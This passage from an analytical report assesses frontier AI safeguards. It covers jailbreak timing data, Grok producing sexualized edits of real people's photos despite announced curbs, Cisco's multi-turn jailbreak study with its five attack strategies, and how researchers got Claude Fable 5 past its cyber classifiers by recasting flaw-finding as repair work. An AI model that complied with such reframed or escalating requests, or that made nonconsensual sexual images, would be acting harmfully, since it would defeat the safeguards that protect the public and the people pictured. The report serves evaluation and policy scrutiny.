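| Other harms and biological misuse, on one model | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

The middle row helps explain GPT-5's reception. The team needed about 30 times as long to break one model's safeguards on biological misuse as on other harmful requests, because the developer had put dedicated work into a narrow set of dangers. Davies said this is how a model can look very robust in its system card and then, soon after release, fail on other requests in screenshots all over social media.

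Davies did not identify the model, so these times may not be GPT-5's. But the same pattern would explain how GPT-5 could go through thousands of hours of expert testing, partly on bioweapons, and then describe an incendiary weapon after three messages.

The first row shows real progress, though the size of the jump depends partly on luck. The team jailbroke the older model in 10 minutes because it already knew a public attack that worked. If the developer had blocked that one attack, the team would have had to look for another, which might have taken much longer even without any deeper improvement in the model's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference, but only for certain categories of malicious request. The institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

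Greater capability alone did not make models much harder to jailbreak. In a contest that the institute ran with Gray Swan, scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Davies attributes the larger gains in resistance to deliberate spending on separate classifiers and extra training. If that is right, harmful responses that a developer spends little to prevent will stay easy to elicit even as its models improve in other ways.

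The time it takes to jailbreak a model is a less useful measure of safety for self-harm. Five hours of expert work is a serious obstacle for someone seeking help with a biological weapon, but a person in distress isn't trying to defeat a filter and may get a harmful reply to an ordinary message. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. For them, the relevant figure is how often the model gives harmful replies when nobody is trying to jailbreak it. A developer could spend heavily on resistance to jailbreaks without improving that figure.

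Few of the institute's times are available for 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story from May, reports that Davies's team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The institute later needed a similar time, a few hours, to get answers about cyberattacks from Claude Fable 5. If hacking was among the harms that took 10 minutes in 2025, developers have since extended some of their stronger protection to it. But the story doesn't specify whether the technique was universal, so the six hours can't be directly compared with the seven in Davies's talk. The team had also become better at attacking. In another test, on a system that the newspaper agreed not to name, it used its own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts until the system gave a recipe for a lethal mixture.

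## Grok image editing after xAI announced restrictions

xAI's safety figures for Grok 4 concerned text. When Grok's image editing caused an international scandal in January 2026, the company's main claim was an announced fix instead of a number. X, the social network that xAI owns, said on January 14 that Grok's account there would no longer edit photos to show real people in revealing clothing. The account largely stopped. Two weeks later, though, journalists asked the Grok chatbot for sexualized edits of one another's photos, and it complied with 29 of 43 requests.

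### What X announced

X users can ask Grok's account to alter a photo, and it posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress people in photos or put them in sexual poses. Most of the people pictured were women, but some were children. Conger, Freedman and Thompson reported in a New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), that the account posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

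X first limited the image tools to paying subscribers. Fortune (2026) noted that X has these users' card details, so in theory it could identify anyone who misused the feature. That might deter some people, but the restriction didn't block subscribers from making any particular edit.

The restrictions announced on January 14 went further. Grok's account would no longer produce "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis" for anyone, including subscribers, and only subscribers could use its remaining image tools. X also promised to block such edits in places where they are illegal, but did not list those places.

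News outlets described different parts of the post announcing the restrictions. Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) reported that Grok would lose the ability to undress people in images in places where such edits are illegal, while TechSpot (2026) reported that X had removed this ability even for paying subscribers. Neither restriction applied to Grok's separate app and website, where Conger and colleagues found that users could still generate sexual content in private.

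### The first re-tests

Outsiders began checking the block immediately, and on January 15 The Washington Times (2026) cited several reports that it was not yet working. X may not have finished rolling it out, so results from the first day or two are weak evidence that it failed.

A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still made images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The block was real but largely limited to bikinis, the example X gave in its announcement.

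Grok's website was much less restricted than Grok on X. WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* describes tests with free accounts in the UK and the US, in which the website removed clothing from people in photos. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, found that the site would generate nudity that Grok on X would not. Some other users told WIRED that they could no longer make the images they used to. xAI may have been changing the site at the time, or treating some accounts or requests differently.

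### Two rounds of requests by Reuters reporters

The most detailed re-test is Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on February 3. Nine reporters, six men and three women in the US and the UK, gave Grok photos of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked it to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They told Grok that the people pictured were friends, coworkers or strangers who had not consented, although all of them were taking part in the test.

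The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the results:

| Dates | Requests | Sexualized images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 14–16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| January 27–28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporters told Grok that the subject had not consented and was particularly vulnerable, for example because they were a survivor of abuse. In 17 of the 45, the reporters said they would use the image to degrade the person.

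Those counts don't show whether the warnings made Grok more cautious, because the number of failed requests that included a warning is missing. But they can be used to calculate minimum compliance rates. Only ten first-round requests failed, so even if all ten included the vulnerability warning, Grok complied with 31 of 41 such requests, or 76%. By the same reasoning, it complied with at least 63% of the requests that mentioned degrading the person.

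The reporters gave Grok an easier test than a jailbreak because they stated the harmful purpose openly. Even a safeguard that detected only the most obvious misuse should have caught many of their requests.

The second round is better evidence about the fix, because the first began on the day of the announcement. But the second round's lower rate doesn't establish that Grok had improved. Assuming the two sets of requests were equally difficult, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than one time in ten even if nothing had changed. The reporters could not tell whether xAI had changed the model or its policies or whether the difference was random, and the company did not answer questions about it.

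Grok failed to produce the requested image 24 times across the two rounds, but it described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases. In others it did not reply, gave a generic error, or returned images of different people who appeared to be computer-generated. Some of the errors may have come from a filter and others from ordinary faults, so counting all 24 as refusals could overstate how often xAI's safeguards worked.

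The reporters also sent identical or nearly identical prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined every time, usually with a warning about consent. This comparison matters more than Grok's exact percentage because it shows that other developers were already blocking these requests. The reporters weren't trying to get past the safeguards, so the test doesn't show that the three chatbots would refuse a disguised request.

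xAI repeatedly sent Reuters the same reply: "Legacy Media Lies." It did not dispute any specific result.

### Whether the fix failed or was too narrow

The results undercut X's announcement more than they contradict it. X had promised a block on Grok's public account, and the reporters agreed that the account was no longer producing as many sexualized images. The chatbot, however, kept complying. The Independent doesn't specify whether the reporters reached the chatbot through the app, the website or another private route.

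The promised block by location may not have applied either. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which US law might have covered. In the UK, sharing an intimate image without consent was already illegal, but creating one became illegal only on February 6, according to Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator. That was nine days after the second round ended.

Almost all of the results were consistent with a close reading of the announcement. But X had also claimed "zero tolerance" for "unwanted sexual content", and few people would have guessed that their protection depended on which version of Grok a stranger used to edit their photo.

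The test is strong evidence that Grok would still make such images for plain requests on those dates, since a product that blocks them should not comply dozens of times. It can't show how often Grok complied with such requests from users in general, because there were only nine reporters, they chose the requests, and some requests followed others in the same conversation. A different mix of poses, photos and warnings could have produced a very different percentage.

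### Estimates from the images Grok posted

Grok's public account offered a rare chance to study what a model had produced for ordinary users, because anyone could collect its posts. Three groups did so:

| Group | Images examined | What it counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | over 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| The New York Times | 525,000 | Sexualized images of women | at least 41% |
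| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | 20,000 | Sexualized images of men, women or children | 65% |

The New York Times used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and people checked a selection. Applying the resulting share to all 4.4 million images gives at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days, or about 41% of the total. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) gives a similar estimate when limited to women. About 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, so roughly 43% of all images showed women in minimal attire.

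CCDH, which had tested GPT-5 on self-harm prompts, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made over about 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualized, which gives an estimate of about three million overall. Sampling error would probably change that estimate by only about 30,000 in either direction.

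The definition makes a much bigger difference. CCDH counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. An ordinary beach picture could qualify. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented. Three million is therefore an estimate of all sexualized images, and the number made without consent is smaller by an unknown amount.

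CCDH's estimate for children is less certain because it rests on 101 images in the sample. Scaling up gives about 23,000 images, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 that covers only sampling error. Mistakes in judging age could widen that range. If the analysis wrongly flagged one image in 1,000, for example, about 20 of the 101 would be errors, though it could also have missed some children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) later described the figure as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This presents an estimate as a minimum and treats every image that met CCDH's broad definition as illegal.

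Elon Musk, who owns X, sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January 2026. The dispute is a reason to check CCDH's work, and the newspaper's separate analysis supports its main conclusion that Grok had posted sexualized images by the million.

None of these estimates measures whether the fix worked, because all three groups collected their images before January 14. They also can't give a compliance rate, since a sample of finished images leaves out the requests that Grok declined. Researchers could repeat the sampling on the public account, but the app and website don't publish what their users make, so outsiders can only send those products test requests, as the reporters did. xAI has the logs needed to calculate how many edits its users request and how many its safeguards stop.

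### What regulators did with the evidence

Ofcom called the announcement "a welcome development", and Malaysia and the Philippines responded by lifting their blocks on Grok. The European Commission said it would assess the changes carefully. In the US, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI asking how it would prevent nonconsensual images, and California's attorney general ordered X and Grok on January 16 to stop generating explicit ones.

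Ofcom had opened an investigation into X on January 12. On February 3, the day the Reuters results came out, it explained that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, which X's announcement had left out. Britain's Online Safety Act generally covers images that users share with one another or find through a search, not images that a chatbot makes for one person in private. The same day, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation into X and xAI, partly to examine whether they had adequate safeguards against harmful edits.

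Ofcom also planned its own tests of X, and of Grok within X, for February and March 2026, using accounts that it controls. Its *Transparency notice* (2023, since updated) describes this research, but Ofcom has not published the results.

On October 14, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and set aside its duties to protect children from legal but harmful material. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case is still open, that Ofcom has made no provisional decision, and that another update is due before the end of the year. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Coverage of the October update, such as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), still cited the Reuters findings, which were by then more than eight months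 old and were limited evidence of how Grok behaved that autumn.

The European Commission is examining what X did before the scandal as well as after it, including whether X properly assessed and reported the risks of Grok before adding it to its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle, who studied X's three annual risk reports, found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". X argued in effect that its controls were adequate without testing Grok, which soon overwhelmed them. The investigation was still pending on December 3, 2026.

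An EU ban on AI tools that create sexual images of people without their consent took effect on December 2. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such images. Enforcement may be uneven, since *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. The ban covers images of intimate body parts and sexually explicit acts. Many of the edits Reuters reporters obtained showed people in swimwear, so Grok might be able to produce the same images again without breaking the new rule.

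## Fifteen closed models tested with one prompt and with whole conversations

Some of the people who jailbroke Grok 4 and GPT-5 did it over several messages, while xAI and OpenAI had mostly reported how those models handled single ones. Cisco compared the two kinds of attack on a larger scale in *Proprietary Problems*, published on May 27, 2026. It attacked 15 closed models from five companies with single prompts and in conversations where the attacker could respond to the model's answers. (Cisco counts Grok 4.1 Fast twice, with reasoning on and off.) Most models did worse in conversation, some much worse, but three from Amazon did better.

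### How Cisco calculated the two rates

The single-turn test was a static attack, in which Cisco sent the same 2,006 prompts to every model, for a total of 30,090 attempts. Each model's attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by 2,006.

The multi-turn test consisted of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations. The attacker adapted to the model's answers and used five main strategies: building up to a request gradually, adopting a persona, keeping the purpose ambiguous, splitting a task into harmless-looking parts, and reframing a request after a refusal. Cisco calculated the success rate by dividing successful attacks by total attacks, so a conversation with five attacks counts five times.

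That comes to about 97 conversations and 466 attacks per model, or 4.8 attacks per conversation. Cisco doesn't define a conversation precisely, but the numbers resemble those in its earlier study of open-weight models. That study, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), applied five strategies to each of 96 harmful objectives. So in the newer study, a "conversation" is probably one objective and an "attack" one strategy's attempt at it.

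An attacker with one objective can try all five strategies, and so would succeed more often than Cisco's rate suggests. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 11.16% of the time. Cisco did not publish the share of conversations with at least one success. At 4.8 attacks per conversation, that share could range from 11%, if the successes were concentrated in the same conversations, to 54%, if each came in a different one.

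### Which models did worse in conversation

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
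| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

The other six models, four of them Claude models and two of them small versions of GPT-5.4, had multi-turn rates between 12% and 16%.

With about 466 attacks per model, the margin of error on a multi-turn rate is roughly two to five points. It is wider if attacks on the same objective tend to succeed or fail together. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and the Claude models is far too large to be due to chance, but Nova 2 Lite and Opus 4.5 are too close to rank.

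The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of strategy. The weakest strategy succeeded 20% of the time on average across all the models, and the strongest succeeded 30% of the time. For every strategy, the success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

The larger or newer model was not always safer. GPT-5.4 failed about twice as often as its small versions, Mini (12.18%) and Nano (12.61%), and Claude Opus 4.6 (16.20%) did somewhat worse than Opus 4.5. A more capable model may be better at carrying out complicated requests, including harmful ones, but Cisco did not test this.

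All three of Amazon's Nova models resisted conversational attacks much better than single-prompt attacks, so conversation doesn't always make a model easier to attack. Nova 2 Lite failed on a third of the single prompts but had the lowest multi-turn failure rate of all.

Cisco doesn't explain the reversal, but its two tests differed in more than length. It chose the single prompts partly because they had a high success rate, so the Nova models may have been weak against particular prompts that the conversational attacker never used. The two tests may also have covered different harmful subjects. To isolate the effect of conversation, Cisco would have to attempt the same objectives with single prompts and in conversations.

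Some of the increase in the other models may also come from the change of prompts, though Cisco's data can't confirm it.

Cisco has suggested that a developer's priorities partly explain the size of the gap, since in both of its studies narrower gaps were more common among companies that publicly emphasize safety. The evidence is mixed. Google's Gemma 3 1B had the smallest gap in the 2025 study, with success rates of 15.33% for single prompts and 25.86% in conversation, and Chang and colleagues credited Google's attention to alignment. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the largest increase in the 2026 study. Gemma 3 1B is also so small that it may have been unable to give a usable harmful answer at the end of a long conversation.

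### Why an attacker who adapts does better

A static test measures resistance to known inputs, so a good score reveals little about a prompt that nobody has written yet.

An adaptive attacker writes the prompt during the attack. A refusal often reveals what triggered it, such as a particular word or a stated purpose, and the attacker can remove that and try again. The attacker can also split the task so that no message looks harmful alone. The model's earlier answers then become part of the text it is continuing, and each new request goes only slightly further. To resist, the model has to assess where the whole conversation is heading.

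Suppose an attacker has five tries, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 23%. If the attacker learns enough from each refusal to raise the odds on the next four tries to 10%, 15%, 20% and then 25%, that chance rises to 56%. The increase from 5% to 23% comes from repetition alone, and the increase from 23% to 56% comes from adapting.

Cisco's results can't separate these two effects, because the single-turn attacker got one message and the multi-turn attacker got several. Conversations in the 2025 study averaged five to ten turns. If five unrelated prompts each had Claude Opus 4.5's single-turn success rate of 2.19%, at least one would succeed 10.5% of the time, which is close to the multi-turn rate of 11.16%. The same calculation gives 13% for GPT-5.4, about half its actual multi-turn rate of 24.68%, and 63% for Gemini 3 Pro, whose actual rate is 73.35%.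 These are rough benchmarks, since real attempts aren't independent, but they make a ninefold increase like GPT-5.4's less surprising. A fairer control would give the single-turn attacker the same number of tries.

Other research gives better evidence that adapting attacks matters in itself. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attacks usually defeated defenses that had looked strong against fixed attacks. The idea that conversations expose weaknesses is older. In 2024, Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, had people attack models over several messages. These attackers often broke defenses that had held up against automated single prompts.

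Some attacks work without a conversation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every plain request that FAR.AI sent but failed almost completely against a single public jailbreak.

### Reasoning mode and the Grok 4.1 card

Turning reasoning on cut Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate by 44.83 points, to about half its previous level, but cut its single-turn rate by only 10.17 points. With several hundred attacks run in each setting, the multi-turn drop is too large to be due to chance.

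Reasoning may help because it lets the model consider the purpose of a conversation before it answers, which would matter most against attacks that hide their purpose. But Cisco compared the two settings without examining the reasoning, and xAI may also have trained them differently. Reasoning does not make every model safer. DeepSeek's R1 often wrote harmful details in its visible reasoning, and did worse than V3 on DeepSeek's own tests.

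Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* described the weaker, non-reasoning setting as the default, but Cisco did not. In xAI's sample code, a developer selects the reasoning version by name, so which version a business uses could depend on a single line of its software.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated November 17, gives very different figures, and reasoning has the opposite effect in them. Lower is better throughout.

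| xAI's test | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, answer rate | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| With a jailbreak in the user's message | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| With a jailbreak in the system prompt | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| AgentHarm, answer rate | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| AgentDojo, attack success rate | 0.05 | 0.01 |

xAI's jailbreak rates of 0.00 to 0.02 and Cisco's 88.30% come from different tests of different versions of the model. xAI used a fixed set of single-turn jailbreak templates on the Grok 4.1 model in its consumer apps, with the apps' system prompt. Cisco tested Grok 4.1 Fast, which developers reach through the API, using an attacker that adapted over a conversation. Cisco also reported single-turn rates of 24% and 34%, but these aren't directly comparable with xAI's rates either, because the prompts and the model version were different.

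In xAI's figures, Grok 4.1 answered fewer requests with a jailbreak than without one, probably because xAI measured whether a jailbreak made the model answer requests it would otherwise have refused. If so, the 0.02 excludes requests that Grok 4.1 answered without a jailbreak, and the total share it would answer is closer to 9% with reasoning on.

The card also corrects xAI's earlier figures. The August card for Grok 4 reported an answer rate of 0.00 on a test described as covering six languages. In November, xAI disclosed that a settings mistake had limited the test to English for both Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast. The 5% and 7% for Grok 4.1 are therefore the first multilingual results. The earlier zeros didn't measure the other five languages, so the higher figures don't show that Grok 4.1 was less safe than Grok 4.

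xAI's input filter was also much weaker under attack. It missed 3% of plain questions about restricted biology, but 20% of those that came with a prompt injection. For restricted chemistry, the misses rose from 0% to 12%. At the time, xAI's framework required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 such questions. The filter alone was enough to meet that limit on plain questions but not on the attacks, where xAI would also have needed the model to refuse much of what got through.

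Microsoft, which offers Grok 4.1 Fast on its cloud service, reached a conclusion closer to Cisco's. It found the non-reasoning version less safe than other models it had evaluated and offered there, with a higher risk of successful jailbreaks. Microsoft gave no jailbreak rate in its summary, but it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem. It also referred customers to a separate xAI card for that version.

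### What the other developers had measured

In 2025, Chang and colleagues called their findings roughly consistent with OpenAI's report that its small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, refused 96.0% to 98.2% of requests in a jailbreak test. That is fair for their single-prompt attacks, which succeeded 6.35% of the time, but not for their attacks in conversation, which succeeded 39.66% of the time.

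Claude Opus 4.5 allows the closest comparison among the closed models because Anthropic had also tested whole conversations. Anthropic's card for the model reports harmless replies to 99.78% of harmful single requests in six languages. The failure rate was therefore 0.22%, about a tenth of Cisco's 2.19%, but Cisco used adversarial requests while Anthropic used straightforward ones. Anthropic wrote that these single-turn tests were "nearing saturation", meaning that its models scored too well for the tests to distinguish between them.

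For the longer test, Anthropic generated conversations of up to 15 turns from 93 test cases in ten areas of risk, and ran each case ten times. Opus 4.5 failed less than 5% of the time in most areas. On deadly weapons, it failed 5% of the time, down from 22% for Opus 4.1. Cisco's figure of 11.16% is higher, but a difference of this size is unsurprising because the two tests make the same kind of measurement with different objectives, attackers and grading rules. Anthropic had also told readers to expect some failures in conversation.

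OpenAI had replaced its StrongReject jailbreak test by early March 2026, nearly three months before Cisco's study came out. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the new test uses conversations in which the attacker can "probe, adapt, and escalate". The card reports the model's worst-case success rate only as a chart, as does OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The attacks are similar in kind to Cisco's, but OpenAI's worst-case score measures something different from Cisco's average over all attacks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 was slightly more robust than GPT-5.2, while Cisco found no clear difference between them. Cisco also doesn't specify how much reasoning it allowed GPT-5.4, which could matter a great deal, judging by Grok.

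In a separate set of simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI reported that 97.7% of GPT-5.4's replies complied with its policies. Counting replies makes the failure rate look smaller than counting conversations would. If each reply independently had a 2.3% chance of being unsafe, 21% of conversations with ten replies would contain at least one unsafe reply. Unsafe replies probably cluster in a few bad conversations, so the real share may well be lower, but it can't be calculated from the rate per reply alone.

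Google DeepMind gives no failure rate for Gemini 3 Pro to compare with Cisco's. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports only changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, such as an improvement of 10.4 percentage points on an automated test of text safety, which can't be converted into a failure rate without the starting level. The card lists jailbreaks and "possible degradation in multi-turn conversations" as the model's main risks. The 73.35% success rate of Cisco's automated attacker is consistent with this warning, but few readers would have guessed a rate that high from the word "possible".

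### How far the results apply

Cisco tested the models through their APIs, without the system prompts and filters that a finished product may have. Some models may still have been filtered. When Cisco launched a public ranking based on similar tests, Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley noted that some cloud providers apply filters that customers can't turn off, so a result may partly reflect those filters.

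A product can be considerably safer than the model alone. Anthropic found that the system prompt on claude.ai made Claude Opus 5, a later model, handle harmful requests better in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. Amy Chang of Cisco, which sells guardrails, told Help Net Security that they reduce risk without eliminating it and that the base model "sets the floor" for any product. Her claim about guardrails is well supported, but her claim about the base model seems too strong, because DeepSeek's filter stopped nearly all of R1's unsafe replies to known jailbreaks.

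Cisco used a curated set of attacks, some chosen because they were difficult, so the success rates don't estimate how often ordinary users get harmful answers. The rates also combine harms of very different severity. Single prompts succeeded most often at producing hate speech, profanity and specialized advice, and a developer might consider some of those answers acceptable. In conversation, attacks about murder succeeded 61% of the time and those about bomb threats 4%, but these figures come from only 75 and 54 attacks across all the models. Each model faced about five attacks per category, which is too few to show which model is safest on a particular subject.

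Cisco did not recheck the success labels for this study, and it does not name the model that wrote the attacks or the judge. In the 2025 study, GPT-3.5 Turbo both wrote the attacks and judged the results. If Cisco used it again, a newer attacker might have succeeded more often, and errors by the judge could have made the reported success rates too high or too low.

Developers have also since updated or replaced the models in the study, so its ranking should not guide a purchase now, though a buyer could repeat the method. Cisco recommends a manual review of any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points, which would have flagged eight of the 15 models. The higher of the two rates would be a better warning sign, because Cisco's rule flags Nova 2 Lite, which resisted conversational attacks best, and would pass a model that failed 60% of the time on both tests.

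## Claude Fable 5 and the bypass that took it offline

On June 12, 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the US Commerce Department put export controls on it because of a single technique. Researchers at Amazon had used the technique to get the model to find flaws in software, a task that its safeguards often blocked. Anthropic switched the model off for everyone, and it stayed off for almost three weeks. Officials regarded the finding as a breach of the safeguards. Anthropic called it minor and stood by its main claim, that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The public evidence supports that claim, but neither side has published a test that would show how dangerous the technique was.

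### What Anthropic claimed at launch

Fable 5 needed strong safeguards because its underlying model is very good at hacking. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, 250 attempts at turning known Firefox crashes into exploits (code that uses a flaw to make a program do what an attacker wants). Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit 88.4% of the time, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

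In Fable 5, a probe that reads the model's internal activity screens all traffic for cyberattack requests. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether the exchange is blocked. If it is, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Other classifiers do the same for biology, chemistry and attempts to train rival models on Fable 5's answers. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback to Opus 4.8.

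Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gave attackers no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 did, and for that reason published no separate cyber scores for it. On one exploit-writing benchmark, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, although on average only after 27 turns. The model wasn't trying to evade them in that test. Several groups did try, and the system card gives their results:

| Attacker | Target | Effort | Result |
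|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan public contest | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Gray Swan private contest | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | Exploited a Firefox flaw |
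| 10a Labs | The classifiers | About 20 hours | Failed to get ransomware |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5% of short tasks |

The automated attacker had completed 57% of the same tasks with Opus 4.8 and its ordinary safeguards, so the new classifiers made a large difference.

In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that the bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in "over 1,000 hours of testing". That estimate averages about 36 seconds per attempt. At the same pace, the 2,000 submissions against Fable 5 would take only about 20 hours, though a serious submission probably took longer. Contestants also couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked, though many real attackers could. Anthropic disclosed these limits in the system card and wrote that it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous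 attack by top experts, a much more modest claim than the 1,000 hours might suggest.

### Three days from launch to shutdown

Shortly after Fable 5's release, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic denied that the screenshots showed a jailbreak, and told SecurityWeek that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. It also distinguished between talking a model out of a refusal, which is possible with nearly every language model, and getting past classifiers that run separately. That distinction is fair, but only Anthropic has the logs needed to show which model wrote each output. At around the same time, Franco was attacking Fable 5 with automated methods for *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*.

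The Amazon report had much larger consequences. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* traces them to the evening of Thursday, June 11, when Amazon called administration officials about a jailbreak its researchers had found. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason to want Fable 5 to succeed, although it also sells its own AI models. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that a source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

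The two sides describe Friday differently, though both accounts could be true. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take the models down because of a national security threat, with no further details.

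The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026) ran a script that kept querying the model and lost access at 9:59 p.m. Eastern.

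The government had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI model already in public use. The Commerce Department's letter relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies, and Dawn reported the stated concern under the headline *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

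The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

### What the Amazon researchers did

Anthropic gave the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for reporting software flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. The researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to check for security problems in open-source code with publicly known flaws and in new code where they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several more steps, some done by hand.

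Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass, because finding, fixing and testing are what defenders do every day, and about 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. She is right that most people would use this work for defense. But a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and Kahn (2026) pointed out in Fortune that an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses. Fable 5 had also refused to look for security problems, then did much the same work when the request was described differently. If Anthropic meant to block that help, the technique was a jailbreak, even if the help is useful to defenders.

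Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer, which makes her opinion less independent, although she told The Atlantic, in a passage Willison quotes, that the company was not paying her. She also had a long-standing view on the policy question, having spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive work from earlier export controls. Her expertise is not in doubt, and her description of the technique mostly matches Anthropic's. Amazon declined to discuss its dealings with the government.

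### The safety margin

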